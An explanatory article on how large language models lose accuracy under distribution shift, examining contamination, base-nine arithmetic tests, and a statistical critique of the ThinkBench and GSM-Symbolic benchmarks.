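# Brittleness of large language models under distribution shift, and what restores their performance

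## What distribution shift means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and people then ask it questions that may or may not resemble that text. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model receives in training and the data it receives in testing or use. Some shift is always present, since people rarely ask a question exactly as it appeared in the training text. The shift usually does no harm, but sometimes a model that answers one question correctly gets a very similar question wrong.

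Brittleness is a loss of accuracy when a task changes but its difficulty and the knowledge it requires stay about the same. For example, a model is brittle if it adds two numbers correctly in a question about apples but incorrectly in the same question about invoices. Failing at research mathematics after passing a school algebra test is not a sign of brittleness, because research mathematics is harder.

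*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) called the AI systems of the time "brittle, data-hungry" and unable to cope with situations that deviate slightly from their training data. More broadly, Chollet argued that enough training data can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the system can handle a new one. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) still describes "brittle behavior" in modern language models, for instance on questions with simple alterations that do not appear in training.

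### Two ways the data can change

Let x be an input, such as a question, and y its correct answer. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each question-answer pair in the training data, and the test distribution Q(x, y) gives the probability of each pair among the questions the model has to answer later. Test questions are in-distribution when they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from it in a specified way. If the difference weren't specified, every new question would count as OOD, because each one differs from the training questions in some way.

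Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, sort shifts by splitting the distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each input is. P(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given input, and so describes the task. In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes. For example, a translation system trained on edited news text might receive misspelled posts from an internet forum. The correct translation of any given sentence stays the same, even though the posts are unlike the news. In a concept shift, which Hupkes and colleagues call label shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review.

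No model can get the mascara example right from those three words alone. When training and test data give contradictory answers to the same input, it is unclear what good behaviour would be, as Hupkes and colleagues note. The usual solution is to add the missing fact to the input. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" is a different input with a single right answer, so the concept shift has become a covariate shift. A prompt that states the task does the same. In Lin and colleagues' formal version of this idea, the covariate-shift assumption may hold given the text X together with outside facts Z, such as who wrote or labelled it, but fail given X alone. The meaning of a wrong answer therefore depends heavily on whether the model was given the test's rules.

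Lin and colleagues also show a limit of importance weighting, the textbook correction for covariate shift. The goal is to estimate the model's average loss under Q, where the loss is a number that grows as answers get worse, but correct answers are often available only for examples from P. Importance weighting therefore averages over the training examples and multiplies each one's loss by the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P, so that examples common in use and rare in training count for more. The method requires overlap, meaning that any text that can occur under Q must have some chance of occurring under P. If a test includes a kind of problem with no counterpart in the training data, reweighting the training examples can't account for it.

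### How developers build and run a model

A modern language model has no single P because it is trained in stages. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole corpus. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of data. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own outputs based on their results, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem.

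Each training stage has its own data, so an input that is common in one stage can be unusual in another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, describe a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The model then fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge to do so, and adding more knowledge would not help.

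After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the text it works on changes from one question to the next and can include text it wrote itself. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one that has learned, usually through RL, to write a long one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to add 66 and 50 in base seven. The model turns this unfamiliar sum into a familiar one by converting the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten. It then adds them to get 83 and converts back to 146, which is correct.

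A model's weights normally stay fixed at test time, except in test-time training, which briefly updates them on the examples that come with the test problem. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context, memory and tools and carries out its actions, without changing the weights. For example, a harness might run the code a model writes and feed back the error messages. Architecture is the design of the network's computation, meaning how its layers are arranged and how information passes between them. Two models can have the same architecture but entirely different weights, and one model can run in many harnesses.

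### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to establish

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can compare the training and test data directly, but developers of commercial language models seldom publish their training data, which would be too large to read in any case. Researchers therefore have to infer whether the test data is new to the model, and none of the few ways to do this is conclusive. Hupkes and colleagues found so many papers that assumed a shift without checking for one that they gave the practice its own category, "assumed shift".

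The simplest way to tell that a question is not in a model's training data is by its date, because a question written after the developer finished collecting data cannot be in it. The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench relies on this and keeps releasing new problems. But a newly written question can still pose an old problem, since people who write examination questions reuse ideas.

Keeping test questions secret guards against contamination, which inflates scores when the questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models showed accuracy gaps of up to 8% between GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, and GSM1k, a freshly written counterpart. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover, therefore keeps the games it uses for scoring private. Secrecy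 protects individual test items, but a developer can still train on public examples of the same format.

The remaining approach is to design tests on which memorised answers are of little use. ThinkBench does this by rewriting existing questions. Sharma and Chopra instead chose rare material, setting 80 programming problems in five "esoteric" languages, which people invent mostly for amusement. They could not inspect any company's training data, so they counted public code repositories on GitHub. They found 684,596 tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The best of the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages under any prompting method.

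Unfamiliarity surely explains a good part of this huge drop, but the drop also reflects the difficulty of the languages themselves, so it is not a clean measurement of brittleness. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and writing a sorting routine in a language with eight commands is harder than writing it in Python, regardless of what the programmer has read before.

Researchers know more about the shift when they do some of the training themselves. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generate mathematics problems from 40 templates, fine-tune a model on some of them and test it on others, so they know the exact shift between fine-tuning and testing. The experiment does not reveal what was in the model's pretraining data.

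### Four degrees of novelty

"Out-of-distribution" can describe anything from a word problem with a changed name to a game nobody has played before. A model may handle one and fail at the other, so it helps to separate four degrees of novelty. The table illustrates each degree with a version of the same easy sum.

| Degree of novelty | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | What is 27 + 15? | 42 |
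| New wording | A shop has 27 lamps and receives 15 more. How many lamps does it have? | 42 |
| New values | What is 38 + 46? | 84 |
| New combinations or greater length | Add 27 and 15, multiply by 3, then subtract 8. | 118 |
| New rules or environments | What is 27 + 15 in base nine? | 43 |

The last row uses the addition procedure taught in school, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base nine, the right-hand digit counts ones and the next digit counts nines. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 43. In base ten, the same sum is 25 + 14 = 39, which is four nines and three ones, so 43 is correct.

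If the question were only "27 + 15", with base nine assumed but not stated, this would be a concept shift, because the same input would have a different correct answer. When the question states the base, it is formally a covariate shift, and the model has the information it needs to answer. A new environment is harder because the model isn't given the rules and has to work them out by acting and observing the results.

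The degrees of shift are not a strict scale of difficulty. Adding two forty-digit numbers may well be harder than adding two short ones in base nine. Longer problems are also harder regardless of shift, so a lower score on them does not by itself show brittleness.

Sun and colleagues divide problems differently, into "exploratory", "compositional" and "transformative" types. Exploratory problems enlarge a familiar one. For example, after learning to count rectangles in an octagon, the model must count them in a dodecagon. Compositional problems combine skills learned separately, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. Both types fit under new combinations or greater length, but transformative problems have no obvious place in the table. In one, the model trains on counting the words that a few letters can form, which it can do by carefully listing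 cases. To solve the test problem, it must overcount the words and then subtract the invalid ones. The rules of the problem are the same, but the solution requires a different method, and whether that method is new depends on which ones the solver already has.

### The base-nine test

The base-nine sum comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of several number bases. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100% right in base ten and 23.4% in base nine. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%.

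GPT-4 seems to have understood the instruction. When Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one in base nine, it answered 90% correctly. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result either. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten, but sums in base eight have more digits still, and GPT-4 scored 82.3% on those without the step-by-step instruction. It also did better in base sixteen than in base nine, scoring 63.0%. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, but hardly anyone uses base nine. The scores follow how common a base is in writing much more closely than how far it is from ten, as one would expect if they depended on the training distribution.

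Different degrees of novelty can also compound. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy in base ten fell from 98.2% to 83.4% when the numbers went from two digits to four. In base nine, the same change cut accuracy by well over half, from 38.6% to 14.6%.

Models have become much better at arithmetic since GPT-4, but number bases other than ten still cause some errors. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 got one digit wrong when adding 411 and 421200 in base five. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models with downloadable weights, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, on numbers of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once. In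 base-seven multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems went unsolved in all 32 attempts. That comparison changes the operation as well as the base, and none of the eight is a leading model of late 2026, but it does show that the weakness persisted in smaller systems after GPT-4.

### The claim, in three parts

Some critics take results like these as evidence of a general limit of neural networks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus traces the "training distribution argument" to a 1998 paper. The argument is that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data, but their generalisations tend to break down outside it. The *Future of AI* chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a reason why this might be permanent. It describes a trained model as a static database whose parameters are frozen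 at the end of training, which makes it "inherently poor at adaptation". On this view, lost performance comes back only if someone retrains the model or replaces its design.

This runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Language models fail under novel shift.
2. A model with fixed weights cannot recover the performance it has lost.
3. Only retraining or a new architecture can restore it.

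The claim that models fail under distribution shift is partly a matter of degree, in the sense of the table above. It could be true for new environments but not for new wording, and for models from 2023 but not for those from 2026.

The claim about fixed weights is too strong if it means that no recovery is possible. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples into GPT-4's prompt, its accuracy on two-digit addition in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4% with no change to its weights. That was still short of the 99.9% it reached in base ten with the same help, and the gains were levelling off. Repeated attempts can also help. One small model tested by Liu and colleagues solved 8% of three-digit additions in base seven on the first attempt and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. To benefit from this, however, a user needs some way to tell which attempt is right. In other cases, help achieves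 very little. Sharma and Chopra found that with up to five rounds of error messages from the language's interpreter, GPT-5.4 improved from 2.5% to 11.2% in the esoteric programming language Befunge-98 and stayed at zero in another, Whitespace. To defend the claim, one would have to specify how much performance a model can regain with fixed weights, on which kinds of novelty, and with what help.

That leaves retraining and architecture as the supposed only remedies, and here a good deal hangs on a word. Chollet does not hold that language models are useless on new problems. In *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, the position is that they cannot build new programs for tasks they have never seen, "at least not on their own", but can serve inside a search process that does. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that some failures are beyond the reach of any change to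 the weights with the data at hand. A model cannot answer a question about yesterday's events if neither its training nor the test input contains them; it has to look them up. (Their own proposal is not a pure case of fixed weights, since it requires a system that can also update its parameters when that is the better response.)

The claim that only retraining or a new architecture can help is testable only if "architecture" is defined narrowly. If the word includes the harness around the network, such as a search process, a memory and a code interpreter, the claim becomes very hard to refute, because any success with better tools would count in its favour. If it means only the design of the network, the claim would be refuted by one case in which a better harness restores lost accuracy while the network and its weights stay the same. Test-time training would not settle the matter either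 way, because it changes the weights, if only briefly, and so counts as retraining.

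## How ThinkBench alters questions and what it found

*ThinkBench* tests new wording, the mildest of the four degrees of novelty. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) were motivated by a gap in the scores of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which they report as 0.74 on American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) questions from 1983 to 2023 but only 0.50 on those from 2024. The median human score barely changed, from 4.81 out of 15 in the earlier years to 5 in 2024. Since o1's training data ended before the 2024 exam, they suspected that the model had been trained on many of the older questions and their answers.

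The scores in fact belong to o1-preview, an early version of o1. Huang and colleagues cite OpenAI's launch report, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), for them, but it gives results only for the 2024 exam, on which o1 scored 74.4% and o1-preview 44.6%. The scores of 0.74 and 0.50 match those of o1-preview in ThinkBench's own runs. The full o1 therefore did about as well on the new exam as o1-preview did on the old ones.

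The drop of 0.24 for o1-preview is too large to be due to chance. The 2024 AIME had 30 questions, so the score of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.09, and the drop is about 2.6 standard errors. The other 15 models in ThinkBench also scored lower on the 2024 questions than on the older ones.

The comparison with human medians is weaker evidence, because the students who sit the exam have changed. In the 1990s fewer than 2,000 typically qualified each year, and the organisers have since changed the qualifying rules substantially, so a steady median over four decades does not show that the questions stayed equally hard. If the early exams were easier, a model would do better on them even if it had never seen them. ThinkBench avoids this problem by comparing each question with altered versions of itself.

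### Rewriting a question without changing its answer

ThinkBench turns questions into semi-factual variants, which change the wording or setting but keep the same correct answer, so the original answer key still works. A counterfactual variant would change the answer too, and someone would have to work out the new one, which is laborious for competition mathematics.

ThinkBench makes one scenario variant of each question, which moves the problem to a new setting. Language models do the rewriting in separate roles, which Huang and colleagues call agents. One rephrasing agent proposes a setting that suits the core of the problem. Another rewrites the question one part at a time, usually a sentence, referring to the parts it has already rewritten. Three verifier agents check the results. The first judges whether the problem can move to the proposed setting. The second checks that each new part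 keeps the original meaning, agrees with the earlier parts and fits the scenario. The third reads the finished question as a whole. Whenever a check fails, the rephrasing agent tries again. In multiple-choice questions, the agents also reword some of the options and shuffle their order, so remembering the letter of the correct answer doesn't help a model.

One of the AIME questions asks for the product xy, where x and y are real numbers greater than 1 and

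log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10.

An exponent inside a logarithm can move to the front, so the two equations become x · log_x(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. Multiplying them gives 4xy = 100, because log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals and their product is 1. The answer is xy = 25.

In the scenario variant, x and y are the growth rates of two plant species, and the task is to find their product. The equation appears unchanged and the answer is still 25. The scenario is not very realistic (one growth rate "raised to the power of the other results in the equation"), but a solver can ignore it.

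GPT-4o solved the original question by a similar route but failed on the version about plants. It used the first equation to write y as x^(10/x), substituted this into the second, and correctly derived x^(1 + 10/x) = 25. The left-hand side equals x times y, so this equation already gave the answer, but GPT-4o did not use it. It then guessed x = 5, which does not satisfy the equation, calculated a product of 125, and gave 400 as its final answer.

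The example consists of one attempt at each version, so it doesn't show that the plants caused the failure. GPT-4o solved only 28% of the older AIME questions, and it could easily have failed the original on a second try. We need many questions or many attempts to tell a slip from a systematic weakness.

The other three variants, which Huang and colleagues call attacks, add noise but leave the question mostly unchanged. TextBugger introduces typing errors. In the example above, it turns "There" into "Ix". CheckList and StressTest append irrelevant text, such as the string "5XeflW1ZJc" for CheckList and the phrase "true is true" for StressTest. ThinkBench applies each attack only once, to keep the number of errors realistic, and a verifier agent checks that the question is still understandable.

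### The questions and the human check

Huang and colleagues altered three sets of questions. AIME-500 has 500 questions from the 1983 to 2023 exams, AIME 2024 has the 30 questions from that year, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. They made four variants of each question, for a total of 2,912 (2,000 + 120 + 792). Guessing hardly ever works on AIME, where an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but a model that guesses at random should get a quarter of the GPQA questions right because each has four options.

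To check the verifier agents' work, Huang and colleagues paid three undergraduates who were good at mathematics to compare the altered versions of all 30 AIME 2024 questions with the originals and their answers. The students found that the original answer was still correct in every case.

The check found no errors in 30 scenario variants, which is reassuring, but the sample was small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The check also left out AIME-500, where small error rates would matter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, solved 460 of the 500 original questions and 408 of their scenario variants. If 5% of those variants were faulty, they would account for about 23 of the 52 lost answers.

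The students did not check GPQA Diamond either, and a published variant from that set contains a misleading hint. The task is to find the structure of the product of a chain of chemical reactions that ends with diethylaminosulfur trifluoride. This reagent puts fluorine atoms into a molecule, so the answer depends on where the fluorine goes, but the scenario variant describes it as known for "sulfur-based modifications". The variant also includes some help that the original does not, such as stating that the first step forms an enolate. The model o1-preview answered the original correctly and the variant incorrectly, which could be brittleness or a reasonable response to the bad hint.

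### The scores

ThinkBench combines the four variants into one accuracy figure:

Acc(altered) = ½ · [Acc(S) + min(Acc(A₁), Acc(A₂), Acc(A₃))]

S is the scenario variant and A₁ to A₃ are the attacks. Half of the score therefore comes from the new scenario and half from whichever attack lowered accuracy the most. On AIME-500, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.816 on the scenario variants and 0.840 under the worst attack, which average to 0.828. The relative gap is the change divided by the original accuracy. R1 scored 0.920 on the originals, so its gap is (0.828 − 0.920) / 0.920, or −10.0%.

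Huang and colleagues ran each of 16 models once at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which answers can vary between runs. For ten of the models, the table shows accuracy on the original questions, then accuracy on the altered questions and the relative gap.

| Model | AIME-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.920 → 0.828 (−10.0%) | 0.800 → 0.750 (−6.3%) | 0.747 → 0.682 (−8.7%) |
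| o3-mini | 0.922 → 0.834 (−9.5%) | 0.767 → 0.717 (−6.5%) | 0.727 → 0.710 (−2.4%) |
| o1-mini | 0.864 → 0.753 (−12.8%) | 0.567 → 0.600 (+5.8%) | 0.592 → 0.564 (−4.7%) |
| o1-preview | 0.742 → 0.659 (−11.2%) | 0.500 → 0.484 (−3.3%) | 0.684 → 0.638 (−6.8%) |
| s1.1-32B | 0.752 → 0.574 (−23.7%) | 0.533 → 0.517 (−3.0%) | 0.525 → 0.508 (−3.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.528 → 0.429 (−18.8%) | 0.367 → 0.333 (−9.3%) | 0.581 → 0.530 (−8.8%) |
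| GPT-4o | 0.278 → 0.197 (−29.1%) | 0.133 → 0.100 (−24.8%) | 0.495 → 0.447 (−9.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 → 0.318 (−25.0%) | 0.200 → 0.167 (−16.5%) | 0.388 → 0.383 (−1.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.132 → 0.087 (−34.1%) | 0.000 → 0.017 | 0.204 → 0.179 (−12.5%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.012 → 0.006 (−50.0%) | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.168 → 0.163 (−3.0%) |

Only the first five are reasoning models. These per-model scores come from the February 2025 preprint. The abstract by Huang and colleagues in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings gives the same numbers of questions and models, and their conference slides repeat the two main average declines, 24.9% on AIME-500 and 11.8% on AIME 2024.

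All 16 models lost accuracy on AIME-500. The losses on GPQA Diamond were smaller, about 6% on average, but lucky guesses can keep a low score from falling further on a multiple-choice test. Llama 3.2 3B, which is not in the table, improved from 0.153 to 0.161, but both scores are below what random guessing should give, so the improvement means very little.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust than the others. Most of them are, if the loss is measured relative to the original score. On AIME-500, R1 lost a tenth of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost almost three tenths. In percentage points, however, R1 lost slightly more, 9.2 against 8.1, and its error rate more than doubled, from 8.0% to 17.2%. The relative gap is a sensible measure of what share of a model's correct answers survive a change of wording, but it makes any low-scoring model look fragile. The finding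 that bigger models are more robust also depends on this measure. Llama 3.1 70B has a smaller relative gap than Llama 3.1 8B, but it lost 10.6 points and the smaller model lost only 4.5.

The combined score also doesn't show whether the new scenarios or the attacks lowered performance more. For some non-reasoning models, it was mainly the new scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.424 to 0.244 on the scenario variants of AIME-500, but only to 0.392 under the worst attack. o3-mini fell by similar amounts, from 0.922 to 0.848 on the scenario variants and 0.820 under the attacks. The outlier was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions, which scored 0.654 on the scenario variants but only 0.494 under the worst attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the small amount of training data may explain its low robustness.

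### The lowest of three attacks

Taking the minimum of three scores can produce a gap even when nothing is wrong with the model. The size of the gap depends on whether ThinkBench takes the minimum for each question or for the whole set.

Suppose it does so for each question, so that a model gets credit only if it solves all three attack variants. A model that solves any question with probability 0.9, altered or not, isn't brittle, but its chance of solving all three attack variants is 0.9³ = 0.729. Averaging this with 0.9 for the scenario variant gives 0.8145, a relative gap of −9.5%, which is almost exactly R1's gap on AIME-500.

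Another model might reach the same 90% by solving the same nine tenths of the questions on every attempt, and its gap would be zero. Taking the minimum for each question would therefore mix brittleness with ordinary inconsistency between attempts, and a single run cannot separate them.

If ThinkBench instead calculates each attack's accuracy over the whole set and takes the lowest of the three, luck matters much less, because good luck on one question offsets bad luck on another. The model that solves each question with probability 0.9 would have an expected gap of about 0.6% on 500 questions and 2.6% on 30.

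Huang and colleagues do not make clear whether the attack score is a minimum for each question or over whole sets. Their formula has an index for the individual question, which suggests the first, but a caption in their appendix describes the score as the "minimum accuracy across three different attacks", which suggests the second.

The scores suggest that the minimum was taken over whole sets rather than for each question. Gemma-2-27B, a fairly weak model at mathematics, solved 31 of the 500 original AIME questions, and its attack score is also 31. If the minimum had been taken for each question, Gemma would have had to solve 31 questions three times out of three, even though it solved only 14 of the scenario variants. Mixtral's attack score also equals its original score, at 6 of 500. Weak models are seldom that consistent at a temperature of 0.7, so R1's gap probably does not result from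 taking the minimum. Without the attacks, R1's decline on AIME-500 is 11.3%, slightly more than the published figure.

(One number in the appendix fits neither reading. It gives s1.1-32B an attack accuracy of 0.478 on AIME 2024, which does not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 30. It does correspond to 43 out of 90, as if this entry were an average over the three attacks. The main results imply 0.533 instead.)

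### How far to trust the averages

The average declines of 24.9% and 11.8% weight every model's relative gap equally, however few questions the model solved. On AIME-500, Mixtral fell from 6 correct answers to 3, which counts as a 50% decline, while R1 lost 46 correct answers, which counts as a 10% decline. On AIME 2024, four models solved none of the original questions and so have no relative gap. Gemma-2-27B solved one original question and scored the equivalent of half a question on the altered versions, which adds another 50% decline to an average over only 12 models.

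Adding up the correct answers of all 16 models avoids this. The total falls by 17.2% on AIME-500 and 6.0% on AIME 2024. Both declines are well below the published averages, but the decline is still much larger on the old questions than on the new ones. For the scenario variants alone, the declines are 19.8% and 6.8%.

The AIME 2024 results are too noisy to show much about individual models. In *MathArena*, a benchmark built from recent mathematics competitions, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N the number of answers. With 30 answers, the standard error is 9 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right and 7 for R1, which scored 0.800. MathArena runs each model four times on every question to reduce this noise, whereas ThinkBench runs it once.

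On AIME 2024, R1 solved 24 of the 30 original questions, 22 scenario variants and 23 questions under the worst attack, an average decline of one and a half questions. ThinkBench compares each question with its own variants, so it matters less whether the 30 questions happened to suit the model. Chance can still affect the results because the model attempted each question only once.

Some models don't fit the overall pattern. On the scenario variants, o3-mini lost 13% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and only 8% on AIME-500. The contrast between old and new questions is clear only when we pool the models, and the 16 models are not independent tests because they all answered the same 30 AIME 2024 questions. If the agents happened to write unusually clear variants of those questions, every model would score higher on them.

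### Choosing among 256 attempts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether extra computation at test time helps on altered questions. They had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, write 256 solutions to each problem, and compared ways of picking the final answer. The simplest is a majority vote. Another uses a process reward model, a separate network that scores the individual steps of a solution, so that the answer can be taken from the solution with the best score.

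On AIME-500, the majority vote scored 0.524 on the original questions and 0.464 on the altered ones. Selecting solutions with Skywork, the best of four process reward models, raised these scores to 0.582 and 0.500. Better selection recovered part of the lost accuracy without changing the weights of the model that wrote the solutions. It helped more on the originals, though, so the relative gap grew from 11.5% to 14.1%. Another process reward model, Math-Shepherd, scored 0.458 on the altered questions, slightly below the majority vote.

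A process reward model from the Qwen series worked best on AIME 2024. It raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 9 on the original questions and from the equivalent of 4 to 9 on the altered ones, leaving no gap. These counts are very small, but the contrast between old and new questions is the same.

### Contamination or brittleness

Huang and colleagues take the larger gap on old questions as a sign of contamination. The argument is easiest to follow with a simple model of how a score comes about. Suppose a language model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions, and can solve any question by reasoning with probability s. Its accuracy on the originals is

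m + (1 − m) · s.

Suppose also that new wording prevents the model from recognising the questions but does not affect its reasoning. Its accuracy on the altered questions is then s, a drop of m · (1 − s). If the model remembers half of the answers and can solve 80% of questions by reasoning, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, even though its reasoning is unchanged.

On questions the model has never seen, m is zero, so contamination should produce a gap only on old questions. A model that reasons worse when the wording changes should show a gap on new questions too.

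Brittleness and contamination call for different responses. A brittle model can solve a problem in one form but fails in another, so it has an ability that could be recovered. With contamination, the original score was too high, and the score on the altered questions is a better estimate of what the model can do. There is no lost performance to restore, so the right response is to use a better test.

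R1's results could be due at least partly to contamination. If memorization alone explains its drop from 0.920 to 0.828, the formula implies that R1 had memorized just over half of AIME-500. That is a large share, but the exams and their answers have been public for years.

The effect of the attacks is harder to explain by memorisation. Adding "true is true" to the end of a question leaves all of the original text in place, and a few typing errors leave most of it, so a model that remembers the question should still recognise it. But the worst attack lowered o3-mini's accuracy on AIME-500 from 0.922 to 0.820, and o1-mini's from 0.864 to 0.750. These drops look more like sensitivity to noise. The attacks did not lower either model's accuracy on AIME 2024, which is puzzling if noise alone is the cause, but that set has only 30 questions, so the result may be luck.

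New scenarios may also fail to stop a model from answering from memory. The question about plants keeps the original equation word for word, so a model that remembers the equation could give the answer without reading about the plants. Balunovic and colleagues object more broadly that altered questions still require the same reasoning patterns as the originals, so alteration reduces contamination without eliminating it. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a set of questions is uncontaminated.

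AIME 2024 questions were probably in the training data of many models. Balunovic and colleagues compared scores on that exam with scores on AIME 2025, and used the results of human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty. A model that matches a certain percentile of students on one exam should match about the same percentile on the other. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this predicts, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose questions are less likely to be in training data.

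If models had also seen some of the 2024 questions, the difference between ThinkBench's gaps on the two sets understates how contaminated the older set is. But if memorization inflated scores on AIME 2024 and rewording removed that effect, the gap on AIME 2024 should have been larger. Either models could still use some of what they had memorized on the scenario variants, or 30 questions were too few to show the effect.

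A newly held exam avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to rewrite the questions. Balunovic and colleagues test models within a few hours or days of a competition. They still found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though these were mostly easy ones and did not affect the overall results. They also found that reasoning models' performance on older competitions carries over well to new ones, which would not happen if the models were mostly reciting answers.

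ThinkBench's scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its API. In later tests by Balunovic and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 91.7%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. Both models came out after the exam, however, so they may have trained on its questions. New variants would give a better measure of the gap in current models, since the original 2,912 have been public long enough to end up in training data.

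## When a lower score on altered questions shows brittleness

ThinkBench changes the wording of a question but keeps its answer. Other tests change the numbers, add irrelevant facts, or alter the problem so that the usual method no longer works. Models usually score lower on the altered questions, but the drop is not always a sign of brittleness, because the altered questions are sometimes harder or less clear, or contamination had made the original scores too high.

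### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into templates. A template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions on them, such as requiring a whole-number answer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31, and the steps stay the same when the prices and times change.

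Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each question, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the variants. The strongest models lost much less: o1-preview went from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%. New numbers did more harm than new names. (Some of the figures for small models look like copying errors. Two versions of Gemma-7B have exactly the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals.)

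Scores also varied from set to set. Chance alone would produce the gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. A model that solves every question with probability 0.79 has a standard deviation of 4.1 points on sets of 100 questions, and Gemma2-9B's was only 3.0. The best and worst of 50 random draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13 or 14 points with a standard deviation of 3.0.

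Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* that several of the reported drops are not statistically significant either. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who really understands a question should get every version of it right, so any variation is a failure. This fairly describes an ideal solver, but a model that gets a fifth of school questions wrong is not one, and the variation in its scores adds little to what we know from its average.

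Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one hard question don't count as 50 independent failures. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and when they adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

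The other 12 models may also have been affected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is easy to miss, and 21 of the 25 models in the 2024 paper scored higher on the originals than they did on average on the variants.

Larger numbers probably explain only part of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution has four equations and errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop.

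In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the numbers small. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", for a total of 36. A language model writes each problem as a formula and proposes new values, and ordinary code calculates the new answer.

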